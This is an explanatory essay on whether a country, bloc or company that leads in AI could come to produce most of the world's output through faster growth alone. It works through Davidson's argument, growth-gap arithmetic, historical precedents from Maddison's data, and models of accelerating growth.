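# Outgrowing the World Economy as a Route to AI-Enabled Dominance

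## What would it mean for one actor to outgrow the world economy?

Outgrowing the world means coming to produce more than the rest of the world combined, and eventually almost all of the world's output, through faster growth alone, without conquering anyone. The actor could be a country, a bloc of allied countries or, at the extreme, a single company. The idea comes from research on advanced artificial intelligence. If AI and robots can do most of the work people now do, whoever leads in AI might grow so much faster than everyone else that the other economies eventually make up a very small share of world output. The fullest statement of the idea is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, a researcher at that nonprofit.

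### Output and how to compare it

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services produced inside its borders in a year. World output is the sum of all countries' GDPs, and a country's share is its GDP divided by that sum.

Measured world output depends on how one converts national currencies into dollars. Using market exchange rates is simple, but it makes poor countries' output look smaller than it is in physical terms, because haircuts, rents and bus rides cost far less there than in rich countries. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same good or service at the same price everywhere. The April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output in 2025 at about $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP.

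The table gives shares for 2025 on both measures. The market-rate shares are World Bank figures, as listed in World Report Now's *GDP by country*, divided by the world total. The PPP shares come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

| Economy | Share at market rates | Share at PPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1% | 14.6% |
| China | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| Germany | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 3.3% |
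| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| India | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| France | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Italy | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| G7 (US, Japan, Germany, UK, France, Italy, Canada) | 44.6% | 28.3% |

Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies in the European Union, together make up 9.4% of the world economy at market rates. The euro area, which covers 21 of the EU's 27 members, makes up 11.4% at PPP. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives newer market-rate figures for the world's two largest economies, based on the IMF's October forecasts. It puts the United States at $32.6 trillion in 2026, about 25% of the world total, and China at $21.6 trillion, about 17%.

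PPP better reflects the volume of things a country makes and the amount of work it can mobilise. Market rates better reflect what it can buy from others, which matters to any country that needs Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese chips. Neither is obviously the right measure for this argument, but the choice determines whether Davidson is correct that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP. The claim holds at market rates, since the G7 alone produces almost 45% and the rest of the EU, South Korea and Australia bring the total above half. It doesn't hold at PPP, because all 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced add up to only 39.4%, and including India would still leave the group just short of half.

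### Growth and shares

An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and rises about nineteenfold in a century. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years.

Growth doesn't change any country's share of the world economy if every country grows at the same rate. Suppose country A starts out R times as large as country B. After t years the ratio between them is R × ((1 + a) / (1 + b))^t, where a and b are their annual growth rates. When a equals b, the ratio stays at R. The American economy was 7.7 times the size of the British one in 2025, and if both grow at 3% a year for a century, it will still be 7.7 times the size. If AI raised every country's growth to 30% a year, the world would be nearly fourteen times richer after a decade, but the shares in the table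 would be the same. The argument therefore requires an AI boom in which one country keeps growing faster than the rest.

A leader's share of the world economy changes with the growth gap, meaning its yearly growth rate minus that of the rest of the world, and with how long that gap lasts. Even a gap that hardly anyone would notice in a single year can have a large effect over a lifetime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the United States growing by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of around 3%. The American economy would have ended up at about 36% of its actual size, which is still about twice the size of Germany's, though the paper puts it at roughly the size of Germany's.

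Today's growth gaps are about that size, and they do not favour rich countries. In 2025 the advanced economies grew by 1.9% and the world as a whole by 2.9% at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's April figures. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reported that the IMF now expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and has warned that the AI boom and high energy costs are widening the divides between economies. So AI may already be affecting which countries grow, but on a far smaller scale than outgrowing the world would require.

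### Three thresholds and three candidates

People who discuss economic dominance can mean quite different things by it, and it helps to keep three levels apart.

The lowest threshold is being the largest single economy. Some country always meets it, currently the United States at market exchange rates and China at purchasing power parity. This position brings influence, but the largest economy can still be much smaller than all the others combined.

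The next stage is producing more than half of world output, which is where outgrowing the world begins. Davidson argues that if bigger economies grow faster after AI, an economy larger than all the others combined could pull away even without trading with them. If it produced less than half, the others could form a trading bloc without it and pull away instead.

The highest threshold is about 99% of world output, where the remaining economies no longer matter much to the leader. The growth needed to get there from half is easy to underestimate, because each additional percentage point requires more relative growth as the share approaches 100%. American output would have to roughly triple relative to everyone else's to go from today's quarter of world output to half, then grow another 99-fold relative to everyone else's to reach 99%.

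All of these are claims about relative size. The rest of the world could be growing and richer than ever while its share of the world economy shrinks towards zero. A leader may also have to choose between becoming richer and becoming more dominant. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, the trades that raise a country's GDP fastest also spread its technology abroad, so a government that cared only about its share would turn some of them down and accept being poorer for a while.

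Davidson considers the United States and China the likely countries to outgrow the rest of the world, either alone or leading a bloc. A US-led bloc would have a great advantage because it would start with close to half of the world economy or more. A single company would start with almost none of it, and Davidson thinks a company is less likely to succeed than a country, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". In the LessWrong discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one critic argues that even a country as small as Israel might do it with a six-month head start in AI, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

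GDP is a poor measure for some of these cases because it counts production by where it happens, not by who owns it. If an American AI company fills Germany with robot plants, their output counts toward German GDP and the German government can tax it, as Davidson notes in the same LessWrong exchange. American firms could therefore own most of the world's production without the United States itself outgrowing any other country. The critic in that exchange also objects that GDP treats all output alike, even though a trillion dollars of robots and power stations adds far more to next year's growth than a trillion dollars of restaurant meals. On that view, a better measure is the leader's share of the output that feeds further growth, which could pass half well before its share of GDP did. No statistical office publishes that figure, so GDP has to be used instead.

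### Where the idea comes from

The underlying concept is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition applies however the actor gained that power and whether or not it uses it.

Most of the later discussion has assumed a military route. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". In outline, AI takes over AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can close it, and the leader designs new weapons and defences until it can disarm its rivals with little damage to itself. The paper lists an explosion in production capacity as just one useful capability, alongside drone swarms and cyberweapons.

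MacAskill and Moorhouse gave economics a larger role. Their paper, also from 2025, surveys the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, including economic concentration. They argue that if wages shrink as a share of income, most of the gains from growth go to owners of capital and land, and others lose the chance to work their way back up. Explosive growth could also widen the differences in growth rates between countries and shorten the time one country needs to outgrow another. They also suggest that a country or company that reached the resources of space first could come to dominate the others without military action and without making them poorer in absolute terms.

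Davidson's essay followed in August 2025. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could get a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. He focused on economic fundamentals and left out whether the leader could win by force and whether other countries would use force to stop it. He calls the essay "speculative and tentative."

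Leaving out military intervention is a reasonable way to isolate the economics, but it omits much of the real problem. A rival that sees itself becoming irrelevant has a motive to act while it still can. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the United States were pulling away towards an overwhelming military advantage, China might have reason to prevent it forcibly. Even if the leader grows peacefully, the result could be war. The economic argument therefore covers at most the case in which no one uses force to stop the leader.

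### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case for outgrowing the world runs like this:

1. AI replaces human labour. It does the cognitive work, such as research, design and management, and it also runs robots that do the physical work, at a cost that competes with wages. The argument needs both halves, since an economy that automated only its offices would still have to find people to build its power stations.
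2. Growth accelerates. At present a rich country cannot use its savings to buy itself a larger workforce, except through immigration. Once machines do the work, it can. Output pays for more machine labour, which produces more output, which pays for more labour again.
3. The leader's advantage widens. Davidson's main reason for expecting this is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, so that whoever is further along is also growing faster.
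4. Trade and copying fail to close the gap. Other countries cannot keep up by pooling their economies, by selling the leader things it needs, or by adopting technology that the leader has paid to invent.
5. The position lasts. When growth finally slows, because technology has reached its limits, the others do not simply catch up.

For a leader to end up with nearly everything and keep it, every step has to hold, so that outcome is less likely than any single step. For illustration, if each of the five steps had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. In reality, one step holding can make another more or less likely. AI good enough to replace nearly all labour makes fast growth more likely, but the same AI in other hands could also speed up copying.

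Passing half of world output for a time is a more modest outcome and requires less. A US-led bloc already produces more than half when measured at market exchange rates, so it needs none of the five. A single country with a large enough head start might get there even if its growth never became superexponential.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI, meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, to speed up growth very much. Anyone who agrees with them can reject the argument at its second step. Davidson finds the fourth step hardest to defend, and tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only by making a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson does not know whether any country would make that effort or how hard it would be.

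## How large a growth gap is needed, and has any country ever had one?

A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, as the United States does at market exchange rates, would reach half after about 55 years of growing 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. With a 10-point gap, it would take 11 years. A few countries, including the United States and China, have held a 2-point gap for about 55 years, but those two started from under 5% of world output.

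### The arithmetic of a constant gap

Let R be the leader's output divided by everyone else's. If the leader grows at rate a and the rest of the world at rate b, with growth compounding continuously, then after t years R is multiplied by e^((a − b) × t), where e is about 2.718. The two growth rates therefore affect R only through the gap between them, a − b. The leader's share of world output is R / (1 + R).

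If a country produces 25% of world output, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's, R, is 1/3. To reach 50%, 90% or 99% of world output, it needs an R of 1, 9 or 99, which means R must rise 3-fold, 27-fold or 297-fold. The number of years this takes is the natural logarithm of that factor divided by the annual growth gap. With a gap of 2 percentage points, for example, the country would reach half of world output in 55 years (1.10 / 0.02). The figures below are calculated in this way and are not forecasts.

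| Constant growth gap | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% | Years from 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 220 | 659 | 1,139 |
| 2 points | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 5 points | 22 | 66 | 114 |
| 10 points | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 70 points | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.1 |

The leader's economy has to double 1.6 more times than everyone else's to reach half of world output, 4.8 more times to reach 90%, and 8.2 more times to reach 99%. A growth gap of 70 percentage points gives the leader about one extra doubling a year.

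The results depend somewhat on the type of growth rate used and the leader's starting share. With annual growth rates instead of continuous ones, a leader growing at 73% while the rest grew at 3% would need 2.1, 6.4 and 11 years. Starting from the American share at PPP, 14.6%, a leader with a 2-point growth gap would take 88 years to reach half of world output.

Even an extraordinary boom could leave a country well short of half of world output if it was brief. If a country that started with a quarter of world output outgrew the rest of the world by 10 percentage points a year for three years, its share would rise to 31%, and it would stay there if growth rates then became equal again.

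The leader's share of world output grows more slowly as it nears 100%. Each year it rises by roughly the growth gap times the leader's share times everyone else's share. With a 2-point gap, the share rises by half a percentage point a year when the leader has 50% of world output, but by only a fiftieth of a point when it has 99%. At that gap, going from 90% to 99% takes 120 years, more than twice as long as going from 25% to 50%.

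### Britain, the United States and China

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output for most of the world's economies back to the year 0, in prices adjusted for purchasing power. *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* gives his figures for selected years, and *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy* extends them to 2003. The gaps below are calculated from those two sources. "Rich countries" is Maddison's grouping of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

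| Economy | Period | Share at start | Share at end | Average gap, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1500–1820 | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| Britain | 1820–1870 | 5.2% | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| Britain | 1870–1950 | 9.1% | 6.5% | −0.5 |
| United States | 1820–1870 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 3.3 |
| United States | 1870–1913 | 8.9% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
| United States | 1913–1950 | 19.1% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| United States | 1950–1973 | 27.3% | 22.0% | −1.2 |
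| Japan | 1950–1973 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 4.3 |
| China | 1973–1990 | 4.6% | 7.8% | 3.3 |
| China | 1990–2003 | 7.8% | 15.1% | 5.7 |
| Rich countries | 1820–1950 | 27.9% | 59.9% | 1.0 |
| Rich countries | 1950–2003 | 59.9% | 49.6% | −0.8 |

The early figures are rough. Maddison noted in *The World Economy* (2003) that only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. He puts Chinese income per head at $600 in both 1500 and 1820, so the difference between his figures for China's output in those years reflects only the change in its population. The later figures are better, and when Jutta Bolt and her coauthors updated the series in an OECD chapter, they concluded that Maddison's 1990 price benchmark still gave the most plausible results.

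In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Maddison's table has no entry for 1900, but its figures of 9.1% for 1870 and 8.3% for 1913 are broadly consistent with his. Davidson's figures imply that Britain outgrew the rest of the world by an average of only about half a percentage point a year over those four centuries. Even in its best half-century the gap was just 1.2 points a year, and Britain's share was below 10% in every year Maddison covers. Including India would raise the 1870 share to about 21%, but Britain held India by force, which outgrowing the world is supposed to avoid.

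The United States did far better. From 1820 to 1950 its output rose about twentyfold relative to everyone else's, an average growth gap of 2.3 percentage points a year for 130 years. Most of that came from population. American income per head rose about 2.4 times as much as the world average, while the population rose about six times as much, as immigrants arrived and settlement spread across the continent. An automated economy would be similar in that machines would also let a country grow by adding workers. But the United States began with a very small economy and a great deal of land, and no large economy has either advantage today.

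Maddison's table has no figure for 1945, when the American share of world output was probably higher than the 27.3% he gives for 1950. The share was so high partly because the war had reduced output in other countries. Japanese output, for example, did not return to its prewar level until 1955. As Europe and Japan recovered, the American share fell to 22% by 1973, even though the American economy more than doubled between 1950 and 1973.

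China's gap has been the largest of the three. After its economic reforms began in 1978, output grew by 7.9% a year for 25 years, against 2.9% in the United States. Its gap over the rest of the world reached 5.7 percentage points between 1990 and 2003. A country with a quarter of world output that held that gap would reach half in 19 years. China was still far short of half in 2025, after more than four decades of rapid growth. The IMF puts its share at 19.6%, though this figure uses newer prices and isn't strictly comparable with Maddison's 15.1% for 2003.

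No single country has come close to producing half of world output in Maddison's modern figures, but the rich countries as a group went from 28% to 60% between 1820 and 1950. They did so by growing an average of only 1 percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. This is the nearest thing to a precedent for a bloc outgrowing the world, but it is weaker than it looks, because Maddison grouped these countries together knowing that they had become rich. By 2003 their share had fallen back to just under half.

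### Would another eightfold rise be enough?

Davidson uses Britain's rise to suggest how far an AI leader might go. He takes industrialisation to have increased the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's eightfold. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If AI did the same for the United States, that ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the country would produce about 72% of world output. China's ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds of world output.

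The multiplication is correct, but the factor of eight is too high. Britain's ratio to the rest of the world had already risen almost fivefold by 1820, with much of the rise coming before the first steam-powered factory. The ratio rose about 3.4-fold from 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution, to 1870. The same increase today would take the United States from 25% of world output to 53%, barely over half. The increase from 1820 to 1870 alone would take it to 38%.

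The units also don't match, because Maddison's figures adjust for purchasing power (PPP) while the 25% for the United States is at market exchange rates. If the United States starts from its share at PPP, an eightfold rise would take it to 58% and a 3.4-fold rise to 37%. The same rises would take China to 66% and 45%. So if the British precedent is taken seriously and measured consistently, it favours China over the United States.

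The British precedent is even less helpful on timing. An eightfold relative rise would take nearly 400 years at Britain's average growth gap, and 36 years at China's pace between 1990 and 2003. To do it in a decade, a country would have to outgrow the rest of the world by about 21 percentage points every year. Britain's history gives no reason to expect that, so the case for it has to rest on AI's effect on growth.

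### How industrial leaders lost share

Britain did try to stop its technology from spreading. In the late 1710s, Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and later laws restricted their emigration and the export of textile machinery and of tools for making iron and steel goods. These laws were hard to enforce. Smugglers could ship a machine in pieces under false labels, and mechanics could take their knowledge abroad without customs officers detecting it.

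Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills around 1811 and had a working power loom in Massachusetts within a few years. Parliament dropped the restrictions on artisans in 1824 and the last of the machinery bans in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell to foreign customers.

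The bans may have delayed Britain's rivals by years or even decades. It's hard to know how fast the United States would have industrialised without them, but they did not preserve Britain's lead. American output was within 2% of Britain's by 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913, and by then Germany had overtaken Britain too. The machine makers' lobbying is also a reason to doubt that a government could keep such a policy for long, because the firms that own the technology can profit by selling it. Copying between AI-run economies could work quite differently, but the conflict of interest between the government and those firms would remain.

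In the twentieth century, the leaders' shares of world output fell mainly because of catch-up growth, the fast growth that a poorer economy can achieve by adopting technology developed elsewhere. From 1952 to 1978, output grew by 8.6% a year in South Korea and 7.9% in Japan, compared with 3.6% in the United States. Maddison attributes East Asia's rapid growth to heavy investment, better education and fast-growing exports. He adds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan benefited from being American allies. The United States wanted these countries to grow, and accepted a smaller share of the world economy as they did.

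The United States did try to isolate China. From 1952 to 1973 it embargoed trade, travel and financial transactions with China, and the Soviet Union imposed its own embargo from 1960. Chinese output grew by 4.4% a year between 1952 and 1978, a little more slowly than the world average, and productivity fell. After 1978 growth nearly doubled. This may show that a determined leading country can hold a rival back, but Maddison's figures cannot separate the effects of the embargo from those of domestic policy, which he partly blames. The embargo years included the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which brought China's economy close to collapse.

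Catch-up growth also tends to fade. As Japan approached the technological frontier, its growth fell to 2.5% a year between 1978 and 2003, slower than in the United States, and its share of world output fell. The countries with gaps of 4 to 6 points in the table were copying existing technology, so their growth is poor evidence for what a country can do once it has to invent the technology itself. Britain between 1820 and 1870 and the United States between 1913 and 1950 are better comparisons, since both were at or near the frontier. Each outgrew the rest of the world by about 1.2 points a year. At that rate, a country starting with a quarter of world output would need more than 90 years to reach half. Both Britain and the United States lost share in the decades after these periods.

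### Lessons from the Great Divergence

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy per person as the poorest in 1820, and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. Income per head in Mali was a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth of it today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

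Income per head and share of world output can move in opposite directions, which limits the Great Divergence as a precedent for one country outgrowing the world. Britain's income per head is much further ahead of Mali's than it was in 1800, but Britain's share of world output at PPP has shrunk to 2.2% because so many other countries industrialised. A second Great Divergence could likewise leave much of the world behind without putting any one country in control of most production.

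In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI should lead to a second divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The Council concludes that AI could significantly raise the output of countries that embrace it, and that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption. It doesn't estimate how much faster the leader would grow than the rest of the world, and it largely sets aside AI that could do every human task, the case that matters most for outgrowing the world.

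Their evidence is mostly about inputs to AI. In May 2025, the United States had about 74% of the AI computing capacity in a dataset covering perhaps 10–20% of the world total. It also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9 billion. The lead looks much smaller when measured by results. The council cites a Microsoft estimate that only seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and that the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months. Use of AI has spread further, with middle-income countries accounting for half of generative AI use in 2024.

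The council's one growth comparison is between the G7 and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Pax Silica's members grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7. Even if AI explained all of that 1.4-point difference, a bloc with a quarter of world output would need almost 80 years at that pace to reach half. AI probably explains little of it, since the United States launched the partnership only at the end of 2025. The council also expects deregulation to add 0.3 to 0.8 points to American growth each year for two decades. If no other country grew any faster, that would raise an American share of 25% of world output to between 26% and 28%.

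The council also describes the last 25 years as a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. It reports that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. This means the EU grew an average of 1.8 points a year more slowly than the rest of the world for 45 years, a larger gap than Britain or America had in its favor when it led the world. An AI boom would have to reverse this trend before it could concentrate output in one rich country.

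### Have first movers gained less each time?

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years to three successive growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. He took this as weak evidence that another jump could come within a century, after which the economy might double in days.

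In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that those who make such a jump early gain an advantage, but that this advantage seems to have shrunk with each transition. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described how the first farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population. Britain, the first industrial country, peaked at around 9% of world output.

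Hanson suggested three causes. The first is that economies now double in fewer human generations, so if a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, the leaders have less time to outbreed everyone else. The second is that information travels better. When groups cannot learn from one another, a new method spreads mainly because the people who have it displace the people who don't. The third is that economies depend on each other more. He argued that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe because industrialisation was a Western European event, and that Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders.

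Maddison's figures support that last claim only from 1820 onwards. Between 1820 and 1913, British output rose by just 16% relative to the rest of Western Europe's, while Western Europe's rose by 63% relative to the rest of the world's. Between 1700 and 1870, by contrast, British output rose about 2.5-fold relative to the rest of Western Europe's, and Western Europe's rose only about 1.7-fold relative to the rest of the world's. Britain had a first-mover advantage over its neighbours for a long time before they caught up.

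A trend across so few transitions is weak evidence, especially as the older ones are poorly documented. Hanson acknowledged that the argument about generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and people can copy software far faster than they can raise children. He expected the next transition to produce moderate inequality, and nothing like a single AI taking over the world. In a separate post, *Flexible Law Wins*, however, he thought large inequalities between places were likely. He expected prosperous, well-balanced economies whose laws could change quickly to gain the most, and where the technology originated to matter less than people in the industry assume.

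Much would depend on how soon other countries followed. Hanson estimated in 2008 that the next growth mode would have a doubling time of between a week and a month. If a country with a quarter of world output began doubling its output every month while the rest of the world kept growing at today's rate, its share would pass half in under two months and 99% in a little over eight. At that speed, other countries would lose almost their entire share of the world economy if they adopted the new machinery a few years late, whereas a delay of that length did Britain's rivals very little harm in the nineteenth century.

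## Why might a lead in AI widen by itself?

If growth keeps speeding up, whoever is further ahead also grows faster, so a lead in output widens by itself. Rich economies have not grown this way for at least 150 years, but Davidson expects AI to change this.

### The feedback loop

Once machines can do people's work, companies can spend part of this year's output on chips, robots and power stations. AI systems running on the chips do cognitive labour and the robots do physical labour, so the economy has more workers next year. Most of them make goods, including more chips and robots. Others do research, which makes the next chips and robots cheaper or better. Both raise output, so companies have more to spend the year after.

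Today the process stalls because workers are scarce. A firm can buy a second lathe, but it is of little use without a second machinist, whom the firm must train or hire away from another employer. In the standard textbook model, where capital earns about a third of national income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%.

Rising output used to increase the supply of labour, though slowly. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, pointed out that over the last 10,000 years rising output led to more people, more tools and better technology, and that the growth of world output sped up greatly. Then, during the demographic transition, richer families began having fewer children, so more output no longer meant more workers. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. On this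 account, AI would let rising output increase the supply of labour again.

However, if AI only moves economies from one steady growth rate to a higher one, as in Hanson's growth modes, the leader stops gaining ground once the others make the same jump.

The research half of the loop could speed up especially fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of worldwide research effort at under 5% a year, and says that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. AI's growth barely affects the total while AI does a small share of the world's thinking, but once AI does as much as people do, the total grows at close to AI's own pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow and expensive experiments.

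### What growth needs in order to accelerate

Replacing workers with machines is enough to make growth fast, but not to make it accelerate. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year after paying for repairs, with no people involved, and the owners reinvest all of it. The stock of machines then grows by 40% a year and doubles about every two years. Twice as many machines make twice as much output, which pays for twice as many new machines, so the growth rate stays at 40%.

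*The AI industrial explosion* models an automated sector that reinvests all its net output in this way, and the sector's growth also settles at a constant rate. Investment from the rest of the economy makes the first doubling happen sooner but does not change the long-run rate.

For the rate itself to rise, a dollar of machines has to produce more each year, which takes better technology. More research effort speeds up discovery, but ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists often combine the two in an equation for the growth rate of technology, A:

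growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. A higher λ means that extra effort helps more, and a higher β means that each advance makes the next one harder. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = λ/β. If r is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple for technology to double.

Whether growth accelerates then depends on how much of the work machines can do. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%, with technology unchanged, and let f be the same figure for research effort. In a simple model where everything else is fixed, growth accelerates if:

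α + f × r > 1

If machines do everything and nothing else is scarce, α and f both equal 1, and any positive r is enough. If scarce land and minerals reduce α to 0.9, r only has to exceed 0.1.

Partial automation makes the condition much harder to meet. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists who model these feedback loops, describes a scenario in which AI does 20% of workers' tasks in every sector, including research. If α starts at a third, this automation raises it to about 0.47 and makes f 0.2, so r would have to exceed 2.7. The result is therefore very sensitive to how close automation is to complete.

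An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips also needs a high r. Better software would have to supply all the additional research effort, so r must exceed 1, or 2 if experiments on those chips matter as much as research labour does. A country that can also build more chips needs a lower r, which is one reason the physical half of the loop matters so much to Davidson's argument.

### Davidson's equation

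The Forethought essay illustrates accelerating growth with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the same constant for every country. The equation implies a growth rate of k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before.

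Suppose one economy starts at 150 and another at 100, and k is 0.0002, so that they begin by growing at 3% and 2% a year. The equation then gives these figures:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 375 | 167 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |
| 33 | 15,000 | 294 | 51 |

In year 33 the smaller economy is nearly three times as rich as at the start and is growing at about 6% a year, faster than almost any rich country today, but it has become tiny relative to the larger one. A few months later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period before something stops the acceleration.

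Davidson uses the equation for a simplified world in which countries neither trade nor learn from one another. It doesn't describe today's world, where the American economy is almost eight times as large as the British one but doesn't grow eight times as fast. The two countries trade with each other and use much the same technology. Davidson then asks how much of the result holds when countries do trade and learn from one another.

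### A constant time lead and a growing ratio

In the example above, the smaller economy takes 16.7 years to reach 150, where the larger one began, and it stays 16.7 years behind from then on. The time lead stays constant whenever two economies follow the same path and one starts further along it, whatever equation describes that path. As growth accelerates, more doublings fit into that time, so the ratio of their outputs rises. If the time lead is L and output doubles every D years throughout it, the leader's output is 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

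Davidson's example starts with one economy 50% larger than another. At 3% growth, the smaller one would need about 14 years to reach the larger one's current output. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lag equals seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

The ratio reaches 128 to 1 only after the leader has doubled every two years for 14 years. When the leader first reaches a two-year doubling time, the ratio is smaller, because the follower is at the leader's level of 14 years earlier and the leader grew more slowly during those years.

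This argument isn't much use as a forecast, because the predicted winner depends on the exchange rate used. At market exchange rates, the American economy is roughly 50% larger than China's, so the example fits those two countries quite well. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is about a third larger than America's, and by the same calculation China would be ten years ahead. With a two-year doubling time, it would end up with about 30 times America's output.

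The size of a country's economy is a poor guide to how far along the growth path it is. Measured by size, the United States is 69 years ahead of Britain, but British companies don't use 1950s technology. It makes more sense to measure the lead by how much sooner one country automates its economy than another, which might be months or a few years.

With a shorter lead, output has to double much faster to reach the same ratio. An output ratio of 9 to 1 requires a lead of 3.2 doublings, and 99 to 1 requires 6.6.

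| Time lead | Doubling time for 9 to 1 | Doubling time for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1 year | 3.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 years | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 14 years | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |

A six-month lead is enough for a 99 to 1 ratio of output only if output doubles about every four weeks. Davidson finds it plausible that both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, at the limits of technology. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that pace, a two-year lead would give a ratio of 4 to 1.

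These ratios compare two economies that would otherwise be equal, but no country produces as much as the rest of the world combined. If a country with a quarter of world output automated two years before everyone else and doubled its output yearly, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 4:3, giving it 57% of the total. A six-month lead would give it only 32%. To reach 90%, it would need a lead of nearly five years, unless growth sped up further.

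### What could break the result

The calculation assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader. The follower might grow more slowly, for example if its government restricts robots or its companies cannot raise the money to build them. It might also grow faster, for example if it has more factories, more electricity and faster permitting, and then the time lead would shrink.

For the lead to widen, the follower must also have to discover everything for itself. If it can copy a new robot design three months after the leader produces it, a two-year lead in that technology shrinks to three months. Trade matters because the equation favours large economies only if each one grows on its own. Countries that pool their markets and research could grow like a single large economy.

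Finally, growth has to continue for long enough. The ratio between two economies on the same path can't exceed the factor by which the leader grew during its time lead, so a ratio of 99 to 1 requires the leader to grow 99-fold in that time. If limits on energy, materials or technology stop its growth after a 20-fold rise, the ratio never goes above 20 to 1. The follower then keeps growing and, in Davidson's example, catches up 14 years after the leader stops.

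### Is AI speeding up AI research?

National growth figures do not yet show an accelerating economy. If the feedback loop is starting, it should appear first in AI research, where AI systems help produce new AI systems.

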